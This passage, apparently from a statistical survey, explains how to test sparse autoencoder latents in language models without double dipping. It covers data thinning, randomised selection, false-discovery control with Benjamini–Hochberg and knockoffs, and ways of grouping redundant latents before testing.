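The search uses $Y^{\text{sel}}$ and the test uses $Y^{\text{inf}}$, which has mean $(1-\epsilon)\mu$ and variance $(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$. The two parts are independent because their covariance is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2-\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2=0$. The first term comes from the shared $Y$, and the second from the noise, which enters the two parts with opposite signs. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) shows that a similar method gives three or more independent parts, so researchers can use thinning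 for cross-validation.

If the researcher gets the variance wrong, the two terms no longer cancel. If $\epsilon=0.5$ and the assumed standard deviation is half the true one, the correlation between the two parts is 0.6, and much of the double dipping remains. Thinning also works for Poisson counts and several other families of distributions, but not for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model answered a question correctly. A related method, data fission, can handle such outcomes by allowing the two parts to be dependent, which makes the test harder to carry out.

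Thinning the behaviour scores has an advantage for rare latents because it keeps every prompt in both stages. A latent that fires on five prompts still has all five in the test.

Tian and Taylor proposed **randomised selection**, which also adds noise before the search but then tests on the original data, conditional on the noisy selection. If each observation has variance $\sigma^2$ and the noise added to it has variance $\tau^2$, Kivaranovic and Leeb showed that the interval is always shorter than $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$ times the ordinary length. Noise with a tenth of the data's variance therefore limits the interval to about 3.3 times the ordinary length, whereas full conditional inference has no such limit. With suitable noise, the p-values are also correct in large samples for Tian and Taylor's non-normal example.

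In simulations with decision trees, Neufeld and colleagues found that randomised selection gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning for the same quality of selection, and that its intervals shortened as the signal grew. *Exact Selective Inference with Randomization* (2022) also reports shorter intervals with randomised selection than with two forms of data splitting. However, each new selection rule needs its own derivation.

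### Working from p-values alone

When researchers have only a list of p-values, they can split each one in two using a method from Perry and Witten (2026), *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*. For an equal split, the method takes the square root of the p-value, multiplies that root by a random number between 0 and 1 to get a second number, and flips a coin to decide which number goes to the search and which to the test. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 might become 0.01 and 0.003. If there is no effect, the two numbers are independent and each is a valid p-value.

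The basic version assumes that the original p-values are independent. The p-values for SAE latents usually are not, because they are computed from the same prompts, but Perry and Witten also extend their method to dependent p-values.

The loss of information in the search is clear when the dictionary is large. A latent with a p-value of $10^{-8}$ gets a search value of $10^{-4}$ or somewhat less, but the smallest search value among 10,000 irrelevant latents is typically also about $10^{-4}$. To distinguish the latent from these, the researcher would have to use a larger share of the information in the search, which leaves less for the test.

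### Automating the derivations

For most conditional methods, a statistician has to work out the selection event for each new algorithm. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, automate this step with a library called AutoSI, in which the user writes the selection algorithm as ordinary Python-style code. Like Lee and colleagues, they hold everything in the data fixed except the test statistic, so the possible datasets lie on a line.

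AutoSI runs the algorithm on the observed data and records every comparison it makes, such as which of two correlations is larger. It then solves for the range of the test statistic over which every comparison would come out the same way, while holding the rest of the data fixed. It repeats this at other values of the statistic to find all those that lead to the same selection, and computes the p-value from the normal distribution restricted to those values.

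AutoSI handles cases that earlier exact methods could not. One is a lasso whose $\lambda$ is chosen by comparing $R^2$ scores (a measure of fit) in three-fold cross-validation, which produces polynomial inequalities of degree twelve. In simulations with 20 features and 100 to 400 observations, AutoSI kept the false positive rate at about 5%. On seven real datasets, it rejected the null hypothesis in 30–84% of trials with the cross-validated lasso, compared with 13–68% for a Bonferroni correction. The Bonferroni correction is a weak comparison because it adjusted for every possible subset of a dataset's features, though the algorithm could have selected only a small fraction of them.

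AutoSI still assumes normal data with a known covariance. It also requires a deterministic algorithm that uses only arithmetic and comparisons, which excludes the exponentials in logistic regression. A search over 32,768 latents is far larger than any in these experiments, and the computing time grows with the complexity of the selection.

### Saliency and attention maps

Selective tests already exist for some neural network explanations, including saliency maps and attention maps. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it affects the output. An attention map shows how much weight a model's attention heads give to each part. Researchers often highlight the highest-scoring parts of an image and then want to know whether that region differs from the rest. An ordinary test is invalid here because it reuses the pixels that the network used to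 choose the region.

Neufeld and colleagues list a test for the saliency maps of graph neural networks among recent applications of selective inference, and Katsuoka and colleagues mention others for the outputs of deep networks. Such a test treats the pixels as noisy measurements of a true image, and the selection event is the set of images for which the network would highlight the same region. If the network's only nonlinear step is turning negative values into zero, its computation is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so the event is a union of pieces that linear inequalities can describe, much as it is for the lasso.

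A small p-value would suggest, for example, that a highlighted patch of a brain scan is really brighter than its surroundings. It wouldn't show which internal features the network used or whether the patch drove the network's answer. The method also fits text poorly, because the tokens of a prompt are not measurements with normal noise.

### What suits prompts and activations

Sample splitting is usually the best choice for a search over latents, partly because it doesn't require the noise to be normal with a known variance. Lee and colleagues' model assumes such noise, treating each prompt's activations as fixed and its behaviour score as random. But a trained network gives the same score every time it runs on the same prompt, so the noise has to represent everything about the prompt that the selected latents leave out. There is little reason to expect this to be normal with a known variance.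 The variance is also hard to estimate when there are more latents than prompts, since a regression on all the latents would fit the scores perfectly.

Splitting is also practical here because an interpretability researcher can often write or generate more prompts and run the network again, whereas a biologist may be unable to collect more cells. Most searches for latents also include a step that no formula describes, such as a person or another model judging whether a latent is interpretable. Splitting and thinning can correct for that step if the judge sees only the data reserved for the search, but full conditional inference, carving and randomised selection cannot.

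The exception is a search that groups the examples by their activations, because assigning the held-out examples to groups then requires using their activations too. Thinning is more useful in that case, and also for rare latents, if its assumptions about the noise are reasonable.

Sample splitting requires the two halves of the data to be independent, but prompts are often related to one another. Katsuoka and colleagues simulated data in which neighbouring observations were correlated and put alternate observations in each half. Sample splitting then produced more false positives than the intended 5%, because the half used for testing resembled the half used for selection.

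Prompts from the same template are correlated. Suppose a researcher writes 50 templates, such as "The capital of X is", and fills each in 20 ways. A random split of the 1,000 prompts would put prompts from nearly every template in both halves, so a latent that responds to the wording of a few templates would also pass the held-out test. The researcher should instead assign 25 whole templates to the search and 25 to the test.

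The test must also allow for the correlation within each half. If 50% of the variation in behaviour scores is between templates, 500 prompts from 25 templates give about as much information about the average score as 48 independent prompts. Treating the 500 as independent would make the confidence interval about a third of the correct width. A simple solution is to average the results within each template and run the test on the 25 averages.

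## Controlling false discoveries across a whole dictionary

Held-out data make each latent's p-value valid, but testing a whole dictionary still produces many false positives. A Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of them but also discards many true findings. A researcher who can accept a few mistakes in a long list usually controls the false discovery rate (FDR) instead.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

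Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the standard method in 1995. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target FDR. The first $k$ latents are the findings. Here is an example with ten latents and a target of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
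| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 to 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.10 | no |

The fifth p-value is the last one below its cut-off, so the researcher reports the first five latents, including the fourth. With a Bonferroni correction at 10% the researcher would report two, and with no correction six.

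The cut-offs come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. Among ten irrelevant latents, an average of 0.48 would have p-values below 0.048, which is 9.6% of a list of five. For a list of six, the estimate is $0.85/6$, or 14%, which is above the target.

The cut-off also depends on how many latents the researcher tests. To report 160 latents out of 32,768 at a 10% target, all 160 p-values must be below 0.0005. If the researcher first cuts the candidates to 512 with a screen that ignores the behaviour score, the p-values only have to be below about 0.03.

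Guo and colleagues used this procedure to choose latents from FDFI's tests, separately for each of their eleven tasks. Controlling the false discovery rate within each task does not guarantee control across the combined list. If the tasks were independent and no latent mattered in any of them, a 10% target in each would give at least one false finding 69% of the time.

### Dependence between latents

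The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, in which, roughly, a high score for one irrelevant latent makes high scores for the others more likely. Latents can violate both conditions. In a TopK SAE, for example, one latent's firing can push another out of the top $k$, so their activations may be negatively correlated.

If the tests can depend on each other in any way, the proven limit on the FDR is $q$ multiplied by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$. For 32,768 latents that sum is about 11, so a 10% target gives a limit of about 110%, which guarantees nothing. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's correction divides the target by the sum, which lowers the p-value cut-off for a list of 160 latents from 0.0005 to about 0.00004. The dependence needed to reach the limit is contrived, so the uncorrected procedure usually does much better than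 this worst case.

Dependence also makes the share of false findings vary more from sample to sample. If 50 irrelevant latents fire on nearly the same prompts, their scores rise and fall together, so the analysis selects none of them in most samples and all 50 in an unlucky one. The share of false findings can therefore average 10% over many studies but be far from 10% in a single study.

### Knockoffs

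The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a p-value for each latent, which is hard to get from a sparse model fitted to hundreds of latents at once. Knockoffs avoid p-values by comparing each latent with a fake copy. They also test a narrower hypothesis, in which a latent counts as irrelevant if it adds no information about the behaviour once the values of all the other latents are known.

1. The researcher generates a fake copy of each latent without looking at the behaviour scores. Swapping any latent with its fake must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, give the recipe for normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a prompt with latent values $x$, the fakes are a random draw

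$$\tilde x\sim N\big(x-D\Sigma^{-1}x,\;\;2D-D\Sigma^{-1}D\big)$$

   where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that the researcher chooses. Each fake has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other latent. Its covariance with its own original is lower by the matching entry of $D$.

2. The researcher fits one sparse model, such as the lasso, to the real and fake columns together.

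3. For each latent, the researcher subtracts the size of the fake's coefficient from the size of the real one, $W_j=|\hat\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$.

4. An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of fakes that win by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of the number of irrelevant latents that win by at least $t$. Let $L(t)$ be the number of latents that lose to their fakes by at least $t$, and $R(t)$ the number that beat them by at least $t$. The knockoff+ rule reports every latent with $W_j\ge T$, where the threshold $T$ is the smallest positive value of $t$, among the sizes of the $W_j$, that satisfies

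$$\frac{1+L(t)}{R(t)}\le q$$

Suppose 13 latents have $W$ values of 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, −1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, and the target false discovery rate is 20%. At $t=0.8$, ten latents beat their fakes by at least $t$ and one fake beats its latent by at least $t$, so the ratio is $(1+1)/10 = 20\%$. The ratio is $3/10$ at $t=0.6$ and $3/11$ at $t=0.4$, both above the target. The threshold is therefore 0.8, and the researcher reports the ten latents with $W \ge 0.8$.

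The extra 1 in the numerator keeps the estimate above zero when no fake wins. It also means that, at a 10% target, the method selects either at least ten latents or none, so a behaviour that depends on five latents would usually yield no findings.

The guarantee holds for any relation between the latents and the behaviour, and it still holds if almost any other measure of importance replaces the coefficients. But the researcher must know the joint distribution of the latents.

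The knockoff method is weaker when some latents are near-copies of each other. If two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and the procedure for generating knockoffs treats them alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, so comparing the two can hardly distinguish them. If two latents are identical, neither adds information beyond the other, so both count as irrelevant even if they matter as a pair. Statisticians have developed knockoffs for whole groups of features to deal with this.

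### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. After keeping the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar estimated their covariances, drew a normally distributed knockoff of each, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs.

With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed it. The knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 knockoffs beat their real latents by that margin or more. The highest-ranked latent had a $W$ of 1.553 and was active on 74% of inputs. The third-ranked latent had a $W$ of 1.289 and was active on only 5%.

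From this, Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the most active latents carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure does not follow, because a latent can also be left off the list when the evidence for it is weak or when it duplicates another latent. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative $W$ values, which go down to −0.445, as a sign of misleading latents, but some negative values are expected because irrelevant latents should score below their fakes about half the time.

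The labels are also a limitation because they describe the reviews, and the experiment did not measure what Pythia-70M did with them. The 129 latents may carry information about sentiment without affecting the model's output, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal.

Enkhbayar also presents the gap between selected and rejected latents as evidence, but the small number of winning fakes is much stronger evidence. The selected latents had an average $W$ of 0.363, which is 5.40 times the average size of $W$ among the rejected ones (0.067), and Cohen's $d$ between the two groups was 1.79. The threshold creates much of this gap, because every selected value is at least 0.158 and every rejected one is below it. If the $W$ values were normal noise with mean zero, splitting them at the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.7.

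The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences used to fit it, and Enkhbayar describes the columns it used in two different ways. If it used all 1,024, including the fakes, the accuracy is unimpressive, because an ordinary least-squares classifier given 1,024 columns of random numbers would match 4,096 random labels about 72% of the time, though an L1 penalty would lower this. If it used only the 129 selected latents, the equivalent figure for random columns is 57%, but Enkhbayar had chosen those latents using the same sentences, which can also inflate the accuracy.

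The fakes are random too, and all the results come from one seed. The largest rejected $W$ was 0.157, just below the threshold, so a new set of fakes would probably change which latents pass. Drawing the fakes many times and reporting how often each latent passes would show which findings are stable.

### Fakes from the wrong distribution

The most serious question is whether the 10% target holds. Enkhbayar says in one place that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, and in another that it rests on a normal approximation to the latents. That approximation is poor. The latent that was active on 5% of inputs had an average activation of 0.161, so it averaged about 3 when it fired and was exactly zero otherwise. A normal variable with a similar average and spread would be negative about 40% of the time, but a latent is never negative.

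Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that an inexact distribution can do. For each irrelevant latent, they define a quantity $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ that measures how easily the data would reveal a swap between the latent and its fake. For the knockoff+ rule,

$$\text{FDR}\le\min_{\varepsilon\ge0}\Big\{q\,e^{\varepsilon}+P\big(\max_j\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j>\varepsilon\big)\Big\}$$

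If every $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is almost certain to be below 0.1, a 10% target gives an FDR of at most about 11%. Each $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is a sum over prompts, so a small mismatch matters more as the dataset grows. The theorem also assumes that each latent has the same set of possible values as its fake. If a latent is often exactly zero but its fake almost never is, the two are so easy to tell apart that $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is in effect infinite, and the bound no longer usefully limits the FDR.

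This limit allows for any importance score, including one that only counts exact zeros. The scores researchers use in practice may be much less sensitive to the mismatch. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, prove that normal fakes can control the FDR in large samples even for yes-or-no features, as long as the score depends only on averages, variances and covariances. The three scores they cover are correlations, least-squares coefficients and coefficients from a lasso corrected for shrinkage.

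They also tested fakes drawn from a normal distribution on HIV data, where the features record genetic mutations and the outcome is drug resistance. With a target FDR of 20%, the measured FDR for one drug was 17.4%, 9% and 12.5% with three scores, and it was near or below the target in almost all the other cases.

These results are encouraging for SAE latents, but they do not cover Enkhbayar's study, because the coefficients of an L1-penalised logistic regression depend on more than averages and covariances. Fan and colleagues conjecture that such scores need fakes that match other properties of the features too. Barber and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which matching only averages and covariances failed to control the FDR for features with extreme values, and a latent that is usually zero and occasionally large is such a feature.

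*ARK* (2023) instead examines whether the practical fakes lie close to a set of perfect ones. Fan and colleagues show that this approach fails when features are 1 or −1 with equal probability and the fakes are normally distributed, so it probably does not work for latents that are usually zero either.

A simulation could test the method by keeping the real activations, generating labels that depend on 50 known latents, running the whole procedure, and measuring what fraction of the selected latents are not among the 50. Averaging this fraction over many repetitions would estimate the FDR for that SAE and set of prompts.

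### Limiting the number of false findings

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, drops both the independence assumptions and the fakes. The framework is for economists who want to know how texts from two groups of people differ, such as the treated and untreated people in an experiment. Each text passes through a language model with a pretrained SAE, and each latent becomes a yes-or-no variable for whether it fired anywhere in the text. The researcher then tests every latent that fired at least once for a difference between the groups.

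Carlson controls the $k$-familywise error rate, the probability of $k$ or more false findings. A Bonferroni correction controls this rate for $k=1$. With $k=5$ and a 5% level, the chance of five or more false findings is at most 5%, however long the list is.

The method estimates the correlations between tests from the data instead of assuming a form for them. Let $X_{ij}$ be the contribution of text $i$ to the test of latent $j$, and $\bar X_j$ its average over the $n$ texts. The computer draws one standard normal number $\xi_i$ for each text and calculates

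$$S_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_j)$$

for every latent. Subtracting the average removes any real effect. Because all the latents share the same $\xi_i$, latents that tend to fire together get similar values of $S_j$, as they do in the real tests. The computer records the $k$-th largest $|S_j|$ and repeats the process many times. The cut-off is the value that the $k$-th largest exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

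If at least $k$ latents pass, the method recalculates the cut-off without most of them, which lowers it, and repeats this until no more pass. Allowing a few errors lowers the cut-off considerably. If 5,420 test statistics were independent and normal, the initial cut-off would be 4.43 standard errors for $k=1$ and 3.57 for $k=5$.

Carlson reanalysed four experiments from three published studies, always at the 5% level:

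| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Findings with $k=1$ | Findings with $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on inflation, after reading an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Survey answers on inflation, after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses at why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | not reported | 128 |

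A Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings in the first experiment. Accounting for the correlations between latents added only nine, and allowing up to four errors added another 56.

Some of the findings matched what the original researchers found by hand. People who had read that pent-up demand caused inflation used words such as "consumer" and "spending" more often, an increase close to the 37.8 percentage points in the original hand-coded measure. They also mentioned the war in Ukraine less and greed more, and the original study had missed the increase in mentions of greed.

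Another language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most. Carlson held out 10–20% of the texts to check these descriptions, testing how well a model could use each one to predict where the latent fired. This check needed held-out texts because the descriptions were based on the main data. The tests of the latents themselves did not, because the SAE came from other data and the error rate already accounts for testing every latent.

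The guarantee requires a small $k$ and a large sample. One of Carlson's conditions is that $(\log pn)^5/n$ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, where $p$ is the number of latents. For the 138 emails it is about 3,300, so the theorem gives little assurance there. Carlson suggests a placebo test: assigning texts to two groups at random and checking that the method finds almost nothing. In the political campaign experiment, the method controlled the error rate in such tests for $k$ up to about 1,700. This test matters most for the email experiment, which has the fewest texts and nearly as many findings as texts.

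A researcher can turn a limit on the number of false findings into a limit on their share. For the 162 findings, there is at most a 5% chance that more than four are false. Carlson shows that the researcher can then add the latents with the next strongest evidence and count every added one as false. Adding 13 gives a list of 175 with at most 17 false findings, or 9.7%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of this particular list is false. FDR control does not support this kind of statement.

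Carlson's framework can also handle regression coefficients, so a researcher could use it to test which latents vary with a model's behaviour score, though the test would still measure association. The framework tests each latent separately, so near-copies of a relevant latent all count as true findings, whereas knockoffs may miss all of them. In the email experiment, three of the 128 findings were latents that responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

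## Grouping features before selecting among them

Several latents often represent the same concept, which can fill a list of findings with near-duplicates or cause single-feature knockoffs to miss all of those latents. Grouping similar latents before testing helps with both problems, but the test stays valid only if the groups are formed without reference to the behaviour.

### Splitting and absorption

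One latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects it with k-sparse probes for a word's first letter. For the letter L, the F1 score jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one, so two latents probably share that concept. For N, the second latent made little difference.

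Feature splitting does not necessarily reflect anything in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial data with only two true features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower SAE loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption is a different problem, in which a latent does not fire on some inputs that contain its concept because a more specific latent fires instead. Suppose every word beginning with S adds the direction $w_1$ to the activation, and the word "short" also adds a perpendicular direction $w_2$, each with length one. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both fire on "short" and the sparsity penalty is $1+1=2$. If the second latent instead has the direction $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a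 penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the one whose S latent does not fire on "short".

Absorption occurred in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the logit of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. A researcher who studied only the S latent would miss such cases. Across many SAEs, the measured absorption rate reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity, though Shi and colleagues point out that the rate depends on three thresholds set by hand.

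Concepts with many values also spread over several latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as years, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents responded to the last digit of a year and others to the decade.

### Redundant latents

When two latents do the same job, testing them one at a time can miss both. Suppose latents A and B each have the value 1, and the behaviour score is their sum, capped at 1:

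$$F=\min(1,\;z_A+z_B)$$

| Intervention | $z_A+z_B$ | Behaviour score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | |
| Ablate A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Attribution also misses them, because the score is flat where the sum is 2, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero for a single ablation, because the score stays flat as the sum falls from 2 to 1. For the joint ablation, it gives each latent $-0.5$, which adds up to the true effect.

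Testing every pair would find A and B, but 32,768 latents make about 537 million pairs. Grouping similar latents first reduces the search to one joint ablation per group.

Something similar happens with attention heads. When researchers ablated the heads in GPT-2 that copy a name from earlier in a sentence, a backup head took over part of the work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main components first and then looks for others that have become important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that such components respond to the damage, arguing that the coupling that offsets the ablation already exists in the intact model. On either account, ablating one component at a time can understate a component's importance.

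### Measuring similarity

The simplest way to form groups is to compare decoder directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered latents by direction in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The median ratio of latents in a cluster to the dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variation was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral, which suggests that some of the latents are redundant.

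The alternative is to compare when latents fire. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recorded whether each latent fired on each sample of a corpus. For each pair, it measured how much knowing whether one latent fired helps predict whether the other did. It then linked the 1% of pairs that scored highest and ran an algorithm that finds densely connected sets, which gave 814 clusters of at least four latents.

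Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly. For example, an SAE might split a concept into one latent for English text and another for French. These latents can have identical directions but never fire together, which gives them a decoder similarity of 1 and a co-activation of 0. Two latents that always fire together but have perpendicular directions have a decoder similarity of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

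Ordinary correlations are poor at finding split latents. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and never on the same one, their correlation is about $-0.01$, close to the zero expected of unrelated latents. In ten million tokens, however, two unrelated latents would fire together about 1,000 times, so a count of zero is strong evidence that they are related. Bhalla and colleagues use this kind of evidence with an Ising model, which estimates how much each latent's firing raises or lowers the probability that another fires, after accounting for the rest. They compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts most clearly, along with the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them. The test was small, and these measures may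 do less well across a whole dictionary.

### Supernodes

When researchers read an attribution graph, they group features by their apparent role on one prompt and call each group a supernode. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", several features related to Texas might form one supernode. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this with GPT-5 mini, which grouped features using written descriptions of what activates them and which tokens they promote. They compared its groups with human ones on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a model read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups and 67% for human groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic groups, because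 GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of description. When the model instead had to pick out texts that activated the supernode, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

In 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Removing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it. The graphs contained only features with a large influence on the answer, so a comparison with other supernodes of similar influence would show whether these effects are specific to the intermediate step.

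Other methods group features by what they do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges features with the same role and name, typically into 30–50 supernodes per graph. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their attributions, which separates features that respond to the same input but push the output in opposite directions. This avoids groups whose members cancel each other, but it makes the groups depend on the behaviour being explained.

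### Co-activation modules

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether groups of latents that fire together control a model's output. Deng, Hu and colleagues ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples, through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer. They kept the five most active latents at each token and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After removing latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a module.

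Without any intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China module changed the model's top answers to Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which are still capitals. Ablating the capital-city module instead reduced the probability of "Beijing" to 6.4%.

They then ablated the module for what the prompt asked about and amplified another. With the China module ablated and the Nigeria module amplified, the model answered "English" with 71% probability when asked for China's main language. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the amplified modules.

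| Success rate (%) | Change the concept (China to Nigeria) | Change the relation (language to capital) | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Country facts, one latent instead of each module | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Word translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb changes, such as past tense | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The modules outperformed single latents, even though each single latent was the one whose ablation changed the model's predictions most. But intervening on a module makes a larger edit, and the comparison did not control for edit size. The interventions also replaced each layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops the SAE's error.

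Deng and colleagues checked whether the ablations caused general damage. When they ablated the country modules, accuracy stayed at 100% for other country questions and for verbs, and was 93% for translation. When they ablated the verb modules, accuracy fell to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, so those modules were much less specific.

The researchers extracted the modules automatically but identified by hand what each one represented. For country facts, they ablated candidate modules and chose those that changed the predictions in the expected way. They ran the steering tests with a differently worded prompt, so the results hold across wordings. But they used the same countries, and modules chosen for their effects are likely to have higher success rates than modules chosen without looking at their effects.

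A correlation of 0.9 is also less informative than it seems. Two latents that fire only on the same single token of a short prompt have a correlation of exactly 1. Some latents in a module may therefore have nothing in common except that they fire on the same token.

### Which groupings leave a later test valid

Reid and Tibshirani (2015), in *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes*, state that in regression with fixed features, clustering that uses only the features needs no correction. For latents, this means that if the groups depend only on the activations, an ordinary test against the behaviour score stays valid given the activations, because fresh random noise in the scores would not change the groups.

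In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the behaviour scores among the prompts, which destroys any relation between the scores and the latents but leaves the groups unchanged. If the prompts are interchangeable, comparing a group's real association with its associations in thousands of shuffles gives a valid p-value.

The rule covers every choice in the grouping, including the number of groups. A researcher who picks the number whose groups best predict the behaviour has used the behaviour scores to form the groups. Groups based on attributions, like those in *ADAG*, need fresh prompts for the same reason.

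The researcher also needs one number to test for each group. The sum of the members' activations and the activation of the member that fires most often are both safe choices. Choosing the member most strongly correlated with the behaviour is double dipping, because the same data are used to select it and to test it. If a group contains ten independent latents unrelated to the behaviour, the most strongly correlated one will pass a test at the 5% level about 40% of the time ($1-0.95^{10}$).

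### Cluster prototypes

Reid and Tibshirani call the member most correlated with the outcome the group's prototype, and give a corrected test for it. Let $t$ be the prototype's score, with its sign chosen so that it is positive, and let $c_j$ be the score of another member whose correlation with the prototype is $r_j$. All scores have a standard deviation of 1. The selection event is that $t\ge|c_j|$ for every other member. Holding fixed $u_j=c_j-r_jt$, the part of each score that is independent of $t$, turns this into a lower limit on $t$, and the p-value comes from the truncated normal distribution, as it does for the lasso:

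$$V=\max_j\,\max\Big(\frac{u_j}{1-r_j},\;\frac{-u_j}{1+r_j}\Big),\qquad p=\frac{1-\Phi(t)}{1-\Phi(V)}$$

Suppose a group has two members with scores of 2.5 and 2.3. The ordinary two-sided p-value for the prototype is 0.012.

| Correlation between the members | Lower limit $V$ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.013 |

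The correction reduces power very little when a group's members are near-copies, because it makes little difference which one is selected, but it reduces power a lot in a loose group. Scores in other groups don't affect the limit, so the researcher gets one p-value per group and can then control the FDR across groups.

In 200 simulations with ten groups of six features, the corrected p-values for irrelevant groups were valid, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the FDR at its target. The test assumes normal noise with a known variance, though an approximate version exists for yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers can avoid these assumptions by choosing the prototypes on one half of the prompts and testing them on the other.

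Reid and Tibshirani also run a lasso on the prototypes alone and compute intervals that account for both selections. Because the prototypes come from different groups, they are less correlated than the full set of features, which often makes the intervals shorter. In simulations with strong correlation within groups, the intervals were generally shorter than those for an ordinary lasso.

### The group lasso and group knockoffs

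The group lasso avoids choosing a representative by keeping or dropping whole groups. It minimises

$$\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{g}\lVert\beta_g\rVert_2$$

where $\beta_g$ holds the coefficients of group $g$. The penalty applies to the length of each group's coefficient vector, so it can set the whole vector to zero. If a group survives, all its coefficients are usually nonzero.

Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, combine this with knockoffs to control the group FDR, the expected share of selected groups in which no member matters. Let $\Sigma=X^\top X$ and let $\tilde X$ hold the fakes. Single-feature knockoffs require

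$$\tilde X^\top\tilde X=\Sigma,\qquad \tilde X^\top X=\Sigma-S$$

where $S$ is diagonal. Group knockoffs allow $S$ to be nonzero within each group's block as well, because the method only ever swaps a whole group with its fakes.

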